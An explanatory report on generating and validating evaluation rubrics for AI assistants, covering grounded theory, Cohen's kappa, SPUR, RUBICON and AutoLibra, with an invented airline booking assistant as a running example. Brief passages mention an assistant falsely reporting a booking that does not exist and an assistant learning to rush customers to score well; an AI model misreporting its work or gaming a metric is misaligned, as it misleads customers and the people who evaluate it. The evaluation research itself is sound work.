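# Building evaluation rubrics automatically from model behaviour, and checking that they still match human intent

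## What a rubric is and why it is built from observed behaviour

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of language models now use them to assess what their models produce. A second language model often does the marking, checking the work against each criterion and returning a score. People can write the rubric themselves, but recently they have also begun to have a model draft it. The model reads records of an AI system at work, groups the recurring mistakes and writes a criterion for each group. This saves labour and can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Checking that the resulting rubric still measures what people care about is a separate and harder problem.

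### Transcripts, criteria and judges

A rubric based on observed behaviour is built from transcripts. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript, also called a "trace" or "trajectory", as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool calls and any intermediate results. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, an assistant can say that a flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation.

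In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. They add that each criterion should stand on its own and that different evaluators checking it independently should reach the same result. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale, while others, which Chen, Han and colleagues call atomic, reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

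Take an invented case. An airline runs a chat assistant that books and changes flights. Its support staff have read 200 conversations and graded each one good or bad, and 60 of them came out bad. Before looking at any conversation, a product manager had drafted this short atomic rubric:

1. The assistant states the price before it takes payment.
2. The assistant repeats the date, the route and the passengers' names, and waits for the customer to confirm them.
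3. If the customer asks about refunds or changes, the answer matches the airline's written policy.
4. The assistant announces a booking only after the booking system has returned a confirmation number.

Each numbered line is a criterion. The judge is a language model that receives one transcript together with the four criteria and returns a verdict on each, ideally with the passage that supports it. Criterion 3 applies only to some conversations, so the judge also needs a way to answer "not applicable". The airline must decide how to combine the verdicts. It could weight them and set a threshold, or it could count a conversation as bad when any applicable criterion fails. Criterion 4 hardly needs a language model, since a few lines of code could compare the announcement with the booking log. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends leaving every such check to code,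 because a model's verdict there adds cost and variation but no information.

### One task or a whole batch

Many published rubrics serve a single task. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), a software-engineering benchmark, the engineers who worked on a task also write its rubric. One of their criteria concerns when a program must lock a mutex (a device that keeps two processes from changing the same data at once), which is sensible for that task but useless for nearly every other. The airline needs one list that a judge can apply to all 200 conversations and to next month's as well. This report covers batch-wide rubrics of this kind.

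Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for coding agents from observed behaviour in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They sampled real conversations between users and a coding agent, along with attempts at benchmark tasks, and prompted two language models to propose behaviours that separate successful work from unsuccessful work. Experts merged overlapping proposals, split broad ones and tightened the definitions until they had 24 features. Thirteen describe the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Most of the rest record the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the change. A model then used this list to label about 150,000 stretches of work, without seeing whether anyone had kept the resulting code.

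On benchmarks, where automatic tests decide success, features such as incomplete implementation and insufficient testing were associated with success rates 15 to 21 percentage points lower. In real use, the associations were weaker and fewer were statistically reliable, partly because success is hard to observe there. Only 4% of the stretches had a label showing how much of the agent's code survived into the final version. A general list can therefore identify problems across very different tasks, but its value is harder to demonstrate in deployment than on benchmarks.

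A criterion for a whole batch has to make sense for transcripts its author has never read, so the author tends to write it as a condition ("if the customer asks about refunds") or in abstract terms. A criterion that is too abstract stops working. *MASRubric* (2026), which concerns systems of several cooperating agents, finds generic quality checklists too coarse to locate the errors that matter.

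### Criteria written in advance and criteria drawn from behaviour

The product manager wrote the airline's rubric before reading any transcripts, and there is a good argument for doing so. A standard fixed in advance can't be adjusted to fit the outputs. Suppose the assistant leaves out baggage fees in all 200 conversations. A method that looks for differences between transcripts will miss the omission because every transcript shares it. Someone who thinks about what a traveller needs to know could list baggage fees without reading any transcripts. Anthropic adds the practical reason that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently, and writing the tests early forces them to settle the difference. Teams that wait end up reverse-engineering their success criteria from a live system.

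The opposing argument is that rubric writers list only the failures they can imagine. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented spreadsheet task. A user wants a "Total" column added to one sheet and the other sheets left alone. A plausible rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that no other sheet has changed. One solver writes live formulas, while another pastes in the computed numbers, which won't update when the data changes. Both get full marks. Someone reading only the rubric would not notice this gap, but comparing the two attempts makes it obvious.

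When the same researchers tested the idea on a spreadsheet benchmark, rubrics from their full pipeline passed 29.5% of 312 wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the source workbook alone. These results don't show that the attempts caused the whole difference, because the pipeline also had a better-engineered prompt and access to the reference solution, and 244 of its 302 rubrics were never repaired. Repairs based on a single attempt left grading unchanged.

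When the researchers repaired rubrics using attempts from three different model families, the rubrics covered 48.6% of the fixes that the benchmark requires, up from 38.5%, on the 27 tasks compared. AI reviewers then audited 19 repairs that a single attempt had not prompted. They judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. One of the harmful repairs made a rubric accept a mistake that all three solvers had made, which is the same problem as with the baggage fee. Each rubric covers a single task, and the researchers checked the repairs on the same outputs that prompted them, so the figures illustrate how the method can work more than they measure how much it would help a batch-wide list.

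Observed behaviour is therefore useful for finding criteria that somebody forgot, but it is a poor guide to what counts as correct. The two methods are easy to combine. The labelling prompt in *RISED* (2026) gives the model a predefined list of behaviours and requires it to use those names wherever they fit. The model may propose a new entry, marked as discovered, only when a behaviour falls outside the list. The airline could do the same by keeping the manager's four criteria and reading the 60 bad conversations for anything those criteria miss.

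### Origins in qualitative social research

The method of reading first and naming categories afterwards comes from sociology. In the 1960s, Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss studied how hospital staff treat dying patients, and they wanted a disciplined way to build a theory from field notes instead of testing one they already had. They called the approach grounded theory. Glaser set out the procedure in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965), which became a chapter of the pair's 1967 book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*.

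The analyst assigns each incident in the notes to every category that fits. Before adding an incident to a category, the analyst compares it with earlier incidents in that category. For example, nurses' remarks about a patient's youth or the children left behind went into a category called "social loss". Comparing those remarks showed that nurses saw some deaths as a greater loss than others and tended to vary their care accordingly. As the analyst makes more comparisons, they merge the categories into fewer, broader ones.

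Researchers stop coding incidents for a category at saturation, when further incidents add nothing new to it. Once Glaser had established that nurses start from a patient's age when they judge social loss, he stopped coding incidents that only confirmed this. He still recorded the case of an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses saw as a great loss, because in her case personality had outweighed age.

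People have since come to use the word "saturation" more loosely. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identifies four meanings. The one closest to automated rubric building is the point at which new material yields no new codes or themes. The paper also notes that any claim of saturation is a prediction about unseen data from seen data. If the airline's last twenty bad conversations produced no new kind of failure, the next twenty probably won't either, so long as customers keep asking for the same sorts of things. Once the airline starts selling group bookings, the earlier conversations no longer support that prediction.

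Labelling incidents without a list fixed beforehand is usually called "open coding". The method is older than the term, which Kelle, in *The Development of Categories*, traces to a book Glaser published in 1978. Kelle also quotes a group of junior researchers who tried to approach their texts with no preconceptions, coded every marginal incident and were overwhelmed by the result. He argues that nobody can observe without some prior concepts, and that the practical problem is to use them without forcing them on the data. The same applies to a language model that labels transcripts, because it has concepts from its training.

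*Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) offers a lighter procedure that doesn't require the analyst to produce a theory. The analyst reads the data closely, codes it, sorts the codes into candidate themes, checks those themes against the coded extracts and the full data set, defines and names them, and writes the report. A modern rubric pipeline follows nearly the same steps, with failure categories in place of themes. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the older grounded-theory sequence for agent transcripts.

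Two of Braun and Clarke's warnings also apply to building rubrics. They object to the phrase "themes emerged" because it hides the analyst's role in selecting the themes. They also warn that how often a theme appears does not determine how important it is. In one study of 26 talk shows, each key theme appeared in between 2 and 22 of the programmes. For the airline, one conversation in which the assistant cancels the wrong person's ticket may deserve a criterion more than a dozen in which it is long-winded.

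Glaser acknowledged that his method does not guarantee that two analysts working on the same data will reach the same categories, and that it cannot both discover a theory and test it. A rubric drawn from the airline's 60 bad conversations has the same limits. It is a proposal that has to be tested on other conversations.

### Concern, rubric and judge

To test such a proposal, we need to separate what people care about, what the rubric states and how the judge applies it. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) use measurement theory to make a similar distinction between a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the individual measurements. They complain that machine-learning practitioners tend to jump straight from the concept to the instrument. *Position* (2025),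 a later paper on the same framework, adds a process of interrogation, in which evaluators question whether the measurements are valid (meaningful and useful for their purpose).

The airline's concern is that travellers should not face unexpected charges. Criterion 1 does not fully capture this, because an assistant that quotes a fare of $240 and adds a $60 baggage fee after payment has still stated a price in advance. The airline can fix this by rewriting the criterion to cover the full price with all fees. If the judge still passes the conversation after the rewrite, the wording is no longer the problem, and the airline needs a better judge or clearer instructions for the one it has.

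Both kinds of gap occur in practice. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark problem about booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but reached a better solution for the customer. The airline might not have considered it better, since a concern always belongs to a particular person or group. The spreadsheet example from Hasanbeig and colleagues shows the other gap. A third solver restyled a header on a sheet it was supposed to leave alone, and the criterion did not specify whether restyling counts as a change, so the verdict depended on the judge. The concern itself can also change, because people revise their standards as they read more outputs, a tendency known as criteria drift.

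### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The usual way to compare two sets of verdicts is to count how often they match, and the usual trouble is that some matches happen by chance. Suppose a second member of the airline's staff grades the same 200 conversations and also marks 60 as bad:

| | Second reviewer: bad | Second reviewer: good |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: bad | 46 | 14 |
| First reviewer: good | 14 | 126 |

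They agree on 172 conversations, or 86%. But each reviewer calls 30% of conversations bad and 70% good, so two people handing out grades at random in those proportions would both say "bad" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "good" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

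κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Jarmak gives an example where two raters agree on 90 items out of 100, a higher rate than the airline's 86%. But each rater passes 90 items, so they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only about 0.44. Because kappa depends heavily on the mix of labels, Jarmak cautions against directly comparing kappas from data with different mixes, and against treating any one threshold as proof that the labels are right.

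The correction for chance agreement matters most when a judge gives every conversation the same label. A judge that marked all 200 conversations as good would match the first reviewer on 140 of them. That 70% agreement looks respectable, but the judge would miss all 60 bad conversations, and its kappa would be 0.

A low kappa between the judge and the reviewers could mean that the rubric lacks a criterion, that the judge misapplies one, or that the reviewers disagree among themselves, and kappa alone can't show which. To narrow it down, the airline can have a person apply the written rubric to the letter on a sample of conversations. If that person and the judge disagree, the likely cause is the judge or ambiguous wording. If they agree with each other but not with the staff's grades, the rubric is more likely at fault.

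## Learning criteria from conversations that are already graded

The airline's staff have graded 200 conversations, and those grades can help write a rubric as well as test a finished one. A language model can read the good and bad conversations and propose criteria that explain the difference. Two systems that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, SPUR and RUBICON, established this approach.

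### From clicks to two lists

In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) present SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). They developed it mainly on conversations from Bing Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot whose users can click a like or dislike button. Each of SPUR's three steps is a prompt to GPT-4.

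In the extraction step, the model reads one conversation that the user liked and summarises, in at most three reasons, how the user expressed satisfaction. It is prompted to keep to the text, to leave the like itself out of the summary, and to answer "NONE" if the user wrote nothing that expresses satisfaction. Disliked conversations go through the same step with a prompt about dissatisfaction.

There are too many reasons to fit in one prompt, so the model condenses them in batches of 100. It writes a rubric of up to ten items from the first batch, then uses that rubric and the second batch to write a new one, and repeats this for each remaining batch. The result is one list of ten signs of satisfaction and another of ten signs of dissatisfaction.

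In the scoring step, the judge reads a new conversation and answers yes or no to each of the twenty items. For each yes, it also rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall view. The final score is the total of the satisfaction ratings minus the total of the dissatisfaction ratings. Suppose an airline customer thanks the assistant (7 points), but has to repeat a request (5) and then discovers that a confirmed booking doesn't exist (10). The conversation scores 7 − 15 = −8. All three behaviours are on the lists that SPUR produced for a booking assistant.

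SPUR's prompt tells the judge to assess only what the user wrote and to read the assistant's replies for context. These lists therefore measure how customers react, so they are not quite rubrics in the airline's sense, where the product manager's four criteria measure what the assistant does.

### How much the learned lists helped

Lin and colleagues used 50,000 de-identified Bing Copilot conversations and three smaller public collections. MWOZ and SGD contain bookings and requests for information, and ReDial contains film recommendations. SPUR learned from only about 400 of the Bing conversations and roughly 60 to 80 from each public collection.

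The public datasets had a label for every turn, but the researchers needed one per conversation. When a conversation had both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, they kept the first label and cut the conversation off where the label changed. For example, if a booking began well and then failed, they labelled the conversation satisfied and removed the part where it failed.

The table gives weighted F1 scores out of 100. For the "dissatisfied" class, F1 combines the share of a method's "dissatisfied" verdicts that are right with the share of dissatisfied conversations it finds. The weighted score averages the F1 scores of all classes, with larger classes counting more. ASAP is an older kind of model that works from numerical representations of the text.

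| Method | Bing Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 77.4 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 74.1 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 57.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| ASAP | 57.0 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 67.6 |

SPUR clearly beat the older model on every dataset except ReDial, where it was slightly ahead. Compared with asking GPT-4 whether the user was satisfied, SPUR scored much higher only on ReDial and slightly lower on SGD. The researchers ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

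The claim that a rubric has to fit its setting has better support. Replacing the Bing lists with lists learned from each collection raised F1 by 20.8% on MWOZ, 9.5% on SGD and 9.2% on ReDial. Fourteen of the twenty MWOZ items had no counterpart in the Bing lists.

### Choosing among candidate criteria

SPUR has little evidence to use when a user neither compliments the chatbot nor complains. Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024), in *RUBICON*, encountered this problem with an assistant that helps programmers debug C# code. They wanted criteria about progress on the task, such as whether the assistant provides a code snippet as a solution.

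They kept SPUR's extraction step but added a description of debugging to the prompt, and asked the model to consider how both the user and the assistant helped or hindered the work. For the summarising step, they supplied the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation (quantity, quality, relevance and manner). One extracted reason was that the assistant couldn't open a file the user had linked. From this, the developers learned that their interface lacked a proper way to supply files.

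The larger change is in how RUBICON chooses the final criteria. SPUR lets the model decide which items to keep at each rewriting. RUBICON has the model add new candidates to a pool with every batch, then removes duplicates. The judge rates how well each candidate describes each training conversation on a five-point scale. The program converts these ratings to scores from 0 to 10 and makes them negative for signs of dissatisfaction. A selection procedure then builds the list by repeatedly adding the candidate that most improves the list as a whole.

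It uses two measures of improvement. Separation is the average total score of the good conversations minus that of the bad ones. If the airline's good conversations average 8 on "the assistant gives the full price before payment" and its bad ones average 3, the candidate adds 5 points of separation. "The assistant is polite", with averages of 9 and 8.5, adds half a point. Sharpness concerns the band of scores in which good and bad conversations mix, which should be narrow. (Anyone reimplementing the method should check the signs, because the published algorithm maximises a sum in which the sharpness term is an error.)

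Two of the researchers graded 100 real conversations, half for training and half for testing. On 20 that both had graded independently, they agreed on 17, which the paper reports as reliability of 0.85 and calls almost perfect. That figure is raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. If each grader called about half the conversations good, they would agree on 50% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.70.

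| Rubric | Separation | Accuracy | Labelled with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 76% | 84% |
| Bing lists, adapted by an engineer | 11.3 | 76% | 64% |
| Bing lists, unchanged | 11.0 | 70% | 58% |
| SPUR, trained on the debugging data | 3.0 | 58% | 28% |

The last column is the share of test conversations whose scores fall in the range where labels reach 90% precision. RUBICON has the highest share and the best separation, but its accuracy only matches that of a list in which an engineer had replaced seven of the twenty items by intuition. There are 50 test conversations, so each one accounts for two percentage points.

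Most of RUBICON's accuracy seems to come from telling the model about debugging. Accuracy fell to 52% without the domain instructions, and to 50% without the maxims as well, because the rubric then passed every conversation. Other ways of selecting from the same pool of candidates reached 72% to 76%. Generating candidates and selecting among them is still in use, though. *Rubricon* (2026), a separate system with nearly the same name, drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak one's.

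### Later tests of SPUR

SPUR has since done poorly as a baseline. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested it in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* on MWOZ, SGD and ReDial, where its F1 scores, averaged equally over the classes, were 36.4, 32.1 and 42.3. Their method, which also learns written criteria but feeds them to a simple statistical classifier, scored 57.3, 63.2 and 63.9. ASAP also beat SPUR.

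Kim and colleagues changed the task, though, by asking for a verdict on every user message and adding a neutral class. SPUR can't produce a neutral verdict, so they had to treat scores near zero as neutral. They also trained the competing models on 80% of the data, whereas Lin and colleagues had used 5%. The result shows that SPUR transfers badly to single messages, but it doesn't overturn the original finding about whole conversations and few labels.

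Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, had users rate each reply they received from 1 to 5 while planning trips, gifts, recipes or courses of study. A SPUR-style judge running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, barely agreed with the ratings, partly because its yes-or-no output could only be converted to a 4 or a 3. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.08. It was still the best of the general-purpose judges at finding turns that left users dissatisfied, with an F1 of 0.30. A judge that also received a summary of how the same user had rated earlier conversations reached a kappa of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.37. Grades depend partly on the person giving them, and a shared list of criteria cannot capture that part.

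### Outcomes in place of opinions

When a task has a checkable answer, correctness can replace the user's opinion as the grade. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) collected worked solutions from language models and kept those that ended in a wrong answer. A model reduced each solution to the steps that influenced the answer, which left out mistakes the solver had abandoned. It then compared those steps with the correct solution, where one was available, and recorded each error as a short description, a keyword and details for recognising it.

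This produced about 250 items for each subject. To grade a new solution, the judge picks the relevant keywords, checks the items filed under them and marks the solution wrong if any item matches. In software engineering, mathematics and chemical engineering, judges with these rubrics caught more of the wrong solutions than judges without them, but also rejected more of the correct ones.

The any-match rule can reject correct solutions because a single false match is enough. If 20 items apply to a correct solution and each has an independent 2% chance of a false match, the judge will reject the solution about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The items are also extracted only from wrong solutions, without checking whether correct solutions contain the same slips.

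The rubrics were still useful for training. A small model trained on mathematics with the rubric judge's verdicts as its reward solved 15.2% of the validation problems, compared with 10.5% when the judge had no rubric and 16.1% when the reward came from checking answers directly. It did best with an added penalty for very short solutions, possibly because a judge that only looks for errors will find few in a short text.

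The work coding agents do in daily use has no answer key. For Critic Rubrics, their list of 24 features, Wang and colleagues used two substitutes, code survival and whether the project accepted the set of changes that included the agent's work. They knew code survival for 4% of the stretches of work and acceptance for 6%. Both are imperfect grades, because a developer may repair the agent's code by hand before accepting it, and one set of changes may combine several conversations.

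Every stretch did have feature labels, so the researchers trained another model, the critic, to predict the features and the outcome together. They then had critics choose among eight attempts at each benchmark problem, using problems that some attempts solve and others don't. Random choice picked a successful attempt 57.9% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained on code survival alone and 73.8% for one trained on the features as well.

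The outcome-only critic beat random choice by 7.0 points when choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random with Claude Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned cues specific to one model. With the features added, the critic beat random choice on both models, by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively. However, another of their training set-ups with the same features scored 45.6% on the eight-attempt test, well below random choice.

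### What a grade leaves out

A thumbs-down comes with no explanation. SPUR uses a model to infer one, and the model may pick something in the text that isn't what annoyed the user. If the airline's customer asks about baggage, gets a slow answer and then a wrong one, and clicks dislike, either answer could be the reason. Written comments remove some of this guesswork, which is why a later method, AutoLibra, starts from them.

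A thumbs-up can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues warn that ratings may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and that users may discover a bug only after they have rated the work. Suppose the airline's assistant confirms a booking that it never made. The customer thanks it, clicks like and discovers the error only at the airport. From this conversation, SPUR would learn that users are satisfied when the assistant confirms bookings promptly. The manager's fourth criterion depends on the booking system rather than the customer's satisfaction, so it would catch the error.

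Some customers leave without giving any feedback, and those who do give it use different channels. During one week in production, Lin and colleagues found that Bing Copilot's users gave relatively more of their praise through clicks and more of their criticism in messages, so clicks alone would understate the complaints. *CAUSE*, a study of task-oriented chatbots, notes that test collections are heavily skewed towards satisfied users, which leaves few failures to learn from. The airline partly avoids the problem because its staff grade every conversation in the sample, though the grades then reflect the staff's standards rather than the customers'.

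### How long conversations become a false criterion

Even accurate grades can produce a bad criterion when a harmless feature tends to accompany the failures. Suppose the airline's model notices that bad conversations are often long, and proposes to penalise any conversation of more than twenty messages. Here are the 200 conversations, sorted by length and by what the customer wanted:

| | Long | Short |
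|---|---|---|
| Changing a flight | 24 of 40 bad (60%) | 6 of 10 bad (60%) |
| Booking a new flight | 4 of 20 bad (20%) | 26 of 130 bad (20%) |
| All conversations | 28 of 60 bad (47%) | 32 of 140 bad (23%) |

In the bottom row, long conversations are twice as likely to be bad as short ones. The criterion would therefore pass a significance test, and a procedure that selects criteria by how well they separate good conversations from bad ones would favour it. But within each kind of request, length makes no difference. Flight changes take more messages, and the assistant handles them badly because it often quotes the wrong change fee.

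A judge using the length criterion would pass a short conversation in which the assistant quoted the wrong fee and penalise a long one in which it sorted out a family's itinerary. If the airline tuned its assistant to score well, the assistant would learn to rush customers. "The customer wants to change a flight" would predict the grades even better, but it would be useless as a criterion because the assistant doesn't control what customers want.

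SPUR's published lists contain items of this sort. The Bing list counts a diverse and lengthy conversation as a sign of satisfaction, the opposite of the pattern at the airline. The booking list counts a customer's change of mind as a sign of dissatisfaction. These items are reasonable for SPUR because it aims to estimate how users feel, and a symptom can predict that as well as a cause can, as long as the two keep occurring together. But if a rubric is meant to improve an assistant, its criteria have to describe causes.

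Comparing the list with criteria that people wrote might expose the mistake, but the airline can also find it in its own grades by comparing similar conversations, as the table does. With more data, it could use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Microsoft's *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* describes a regression of user satisfaction on task complexity, task completion and the number of user messages. However, the satisfaction scores came from SPUR, and if the list of criteria used to produce them rewards long conversations, part of any link between satisfaction and message count comes from the scoring itself.

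Sorting and regression work only for factors that somebody thought to record. A more direct test is to change one thing and grade again. The airline could take a long conversation with a wrong change fee, correct only the fee, and have a member of staff who hasn't seen the original grade it. If conversations edited this way are usually graded good, the fee was the problem. The manager's third criterion already covers this, because it requires answers about changes to match the written policy.

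## Turning written feedback into metrics

If the airline's reviewers had written "it quoted the wrong change fee" beside their bad grades, nobody would have needed to edit and regrade conversations to find the cause. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns free-text comments like this about an AI agent into a list of criteria, called metrics, and then measures how many of the comments the metrics account for.

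### From comment to metric

AutoLibra needs one comment per transcript, which the reviewer writes after reading the whole transcript. Reviewers have to name specific behaviour they found good or bad, and can't give general praise, such as calling the agent good at its task. Each comment takes less than five minutes, so the airline could cover all 200 of its conversations in under 17 hours.

A language model, GPT-4o, first breaks every comment into aspects. An aspect consists of a behaviour, the feedback on that behaviour, and a positive or negative sign. For example, one user praised an agent for a consistent holiday itinerary but complained that it had frozen in the last couple of minutes. The positive aspect covers the steps in which the agent planned 20 days in the Maldives, and the negative aspect covers the freeze. Most comments contain one or two aspects.

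Tying a remark to a place in the transcript can make it more informative. One reviewer wrote that a web agent had not selected the two older iPhones it was asked to compare. The model traced this to a drop-down menu where the agent had picked an iPhone 16 Pro, so the remark became evidence about how well the agent operates web pages.

Another model, o3-mini, sorts the aspects from all the transcripts into N groups. It writes up each group as a metric, with a definition and lists of good and bad behaviours. Praise and complaints can share a metric. A user who liked how quickly an agent ran a script and the user whose agent froze were both commenting on responsiveness. An earlier version of *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) includes a metric for the dungeon game MiniHack that covers navigating to important places. Its good behaviours include moving south and reaching the stairs,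 and its bad ones include repeatedly trying to kick a goblin instead.

The researchers had tried K-means, a standard statistical method for grouping data, but it mostly grouped the aspects by task. At the airline, K-means would put all remarks about refunds together, whether the assistant had misquoted the policy or been rude. The researchers therefore prompted the language model to group only very similar behaviours, but not to limit a metric to one website or character.

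A judge then marks each transcript +1, −1 or not applicable on every metric. Zhu and colleagues call each +1 or −1 a trait of the transcript. A metric's score is the share of +1 marks among the transcripts it applies to. If the airline's assistant quotes the right price in 30 conversations and the wrong one in 10, and prices don't come up in the other 160, the score is 75%.

### Coverage and redundancy

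To test the metrics, GPT-4o compares the traits of each transcript with the aspects of the human comment on it. For each aspect it picks the best matching trait or decides that there is none. It may match complaints only with −1 traits and praise only with +1 traits. The matches feed two measures:

coverage = aspects with a matching trait / all aspects

redundancy = traits that match no aspect / all traits

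Suppose the airline's staff comment on 30 conversations. Their comments contain 50 aspects, and the judge finds 60 traits. If 40 of the aspects have a matching trait, coverage is 40/50, or 80%. If 36 of the traits match an aspect, the other 24 don't, so redundancy is 24/60, or 40%. There are fewer matched traits than matched aspects because two remarks about the same thing can match the same trait.

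An aspect can go unmatched because no metric covers it or because the judge disagreed with the reviewer. In one case, a user asked a web agent to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa, and the agent saved a chicken stew. The reviewer complained about the missing ingredients but added that the agent had found a recipe efficiently. The complaint matched a −1 on meeting the task's requirements, but the praise went unmatched because the judge had marked the efficiency metric as not applicable. Coverage was therefore one aspect out of two, and three of the four traits were redundant. Low coverage, like a low kappa, doesn't show whether the metrics or the judge needs fixing.

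### Choosing the number of metrics

Adding metrics tends to raise coverage up to a point, but it also raises redundancy because the judge has more traits to find. To balance the two, AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each, keeps those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, and picks the least redundant. It then repeats the search with set sizes within two metrics of the winner's until the results settle, normally within three rounds. Genetic algorithms and other more elaborate searches did no better.

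For instance, six metrics might cover 76% of the airline's aspects with 35% redundancy, eight might cover 80% with 40%, and eleven might also cover 80% but with 52%. AutoLibra would reject the set of six for its lower coverage and choose eight over eleven for its lower redundancy. The one-point margin is narrow, though, because in most of the experiments the researchers built the metrics from 80 transcripts with one or two aspects each. A single aspect therefore changed coverage by about a point, so one reviewer's remark could decide which set was chosen.

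Neither coverage nor redundancy penalises vague metrics. If the airline had a single metric, "handles the request well", a lenient matcher might match it to nearly every complaint. Coverage would be high and redundancy close to zero, but the airline would learn nothing about what to fix. AutoLibra's safeguards are a prompt specifying narrow groups and a starting range that excludes very short lists of metrics.

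The metrics AutoLibra produces for Sotopia, a simulation in which agents act out social situations, still tend to be broad. Sotopia's designers score agents on seven dimensions, including knowledge, secrets and financial benefits. AutoLibra has a single metric for achieving goals in place of these three, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to minimising redundancy.

### How well the metrics captured the comments

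The best coverage ranged from 60% on Sotopia to 88% on WebArena and WebVoyager, two collections of web tasks. Coverage levelled off once there were six to ten metrics, depending on the dataset. The researchers attributed Sotopia's low coverage to the variety of its tasks. They held back a fifth of the transcripts, and coverage of the comments on these was less than five percentage points lower.

Removing the lists of good and bad behaviours reduced coverage by up to 30 points, with the largest drop on CoGym, where people work alongside an agent. The judge often could not recognise what the users had meant from a definition alone.

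People checked 40 outputs from each step on each of five datasets and marked whether each output was completely correct. Across all five datasets, they accepted 95% of the aspects, 92% of the judge's marks and 90% of the matches. The lowest figure for a single dataset was 83%, for matching on WebVoyager, with a margin of error of about 12 points because the sample was only 40 items. The researchers' four-point margin applies only to the averages over all five datasets.

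These are acceptance rates, and reviewers who see the model's answer first may be more lenient than reviewers who label from scratch. Coverage also depends on every step, so errors can compound. If the errors are independent, the chance that an aspect, the judge's mark and the match are all correct is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90, or about 79%.

Zhu and colleagues did not check the grouping step directly, because they considered it too time-consuming for people to sort more than 400 aspects. They treat good coverage as indirect evidence that the groups make sense, but this evidence is weak. If AutoLibra merged "quotes the wrong change fee" and "leaves out the baggage fee" into one metric called "price accuracy", coverage might be just as high as with two metrics. Yet the airline would have to correct a fee table to fix the first problem and change the order of the conversation to fix the second. A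 quicker check would be to show people pairs of aspects and ask whether they belong together.

Comparison with experts' existing failure categories gives some further support. On CoGym, nine metrics built from users' comments corresponded to all five of the experts' categories, although the frequencies agreed only roughly. The experts found problems with situational awareness in 40% of cases, while the judge found failures on the corresponding metric in 24%. On WebVoyager, AutoLibra split the experts' largest category, getting stuck while navigating, into four, including poor recovery from errors and failure to deal with access barriers. It also found two common problems the experts hadn't listed, poor search strategy and poor final summaries.

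Coverage doesn't show whether the metrics agree with people's overall verdicts, because an assistant can do badly on a behaviour that reviewers often mention and still satisfy them. *AutoMetrics* (2025) tests generated metrics by how well they correlate with human ratings, using about 80 rated examples. Its correlations were up to 33.4% higher than those of existing methods. It still recommends that experts review the metrics, because automatic filtering misses some that correlate with the ratings by coincidence, as conversation length did at the airline.

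### Adding metrics as the agent improves

As an agent improves, it starts to fail in new ways. Once the airline's assistant quotes the right fees, customers may trust it with group bookings, which it handles badly. When new comments arrive, AutoLibra gives the grouping model the existing metrics and prompts it not to change their definitions. The model may add new behaviours to the lists under an existing metric or, if necessary, create a new metric. Zhu and colleagues compare this to how programmers keep old unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) so that new features don't break existing ones.

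Writing a new set of metrics in every round did not reduce coverage. The researchers chose to keep old definitions unchanged for consistency, which may also guard against rubric drift. The airline can say that price accuracy rose from 60% to 75% only if the metric meant the same thing both times.

The rule doesn't fully guarantee this. The definitions stay fixed, but the lists of examples grow, and the drop of up to 30 points without examples suggests how much the judge relies on them. A new example could change the verdict on an old transcript, so a team that wants to compare rounds should regrade the old transcripts with the current lists. The rule also doesn't say when to retire a metric that is no longer useful.

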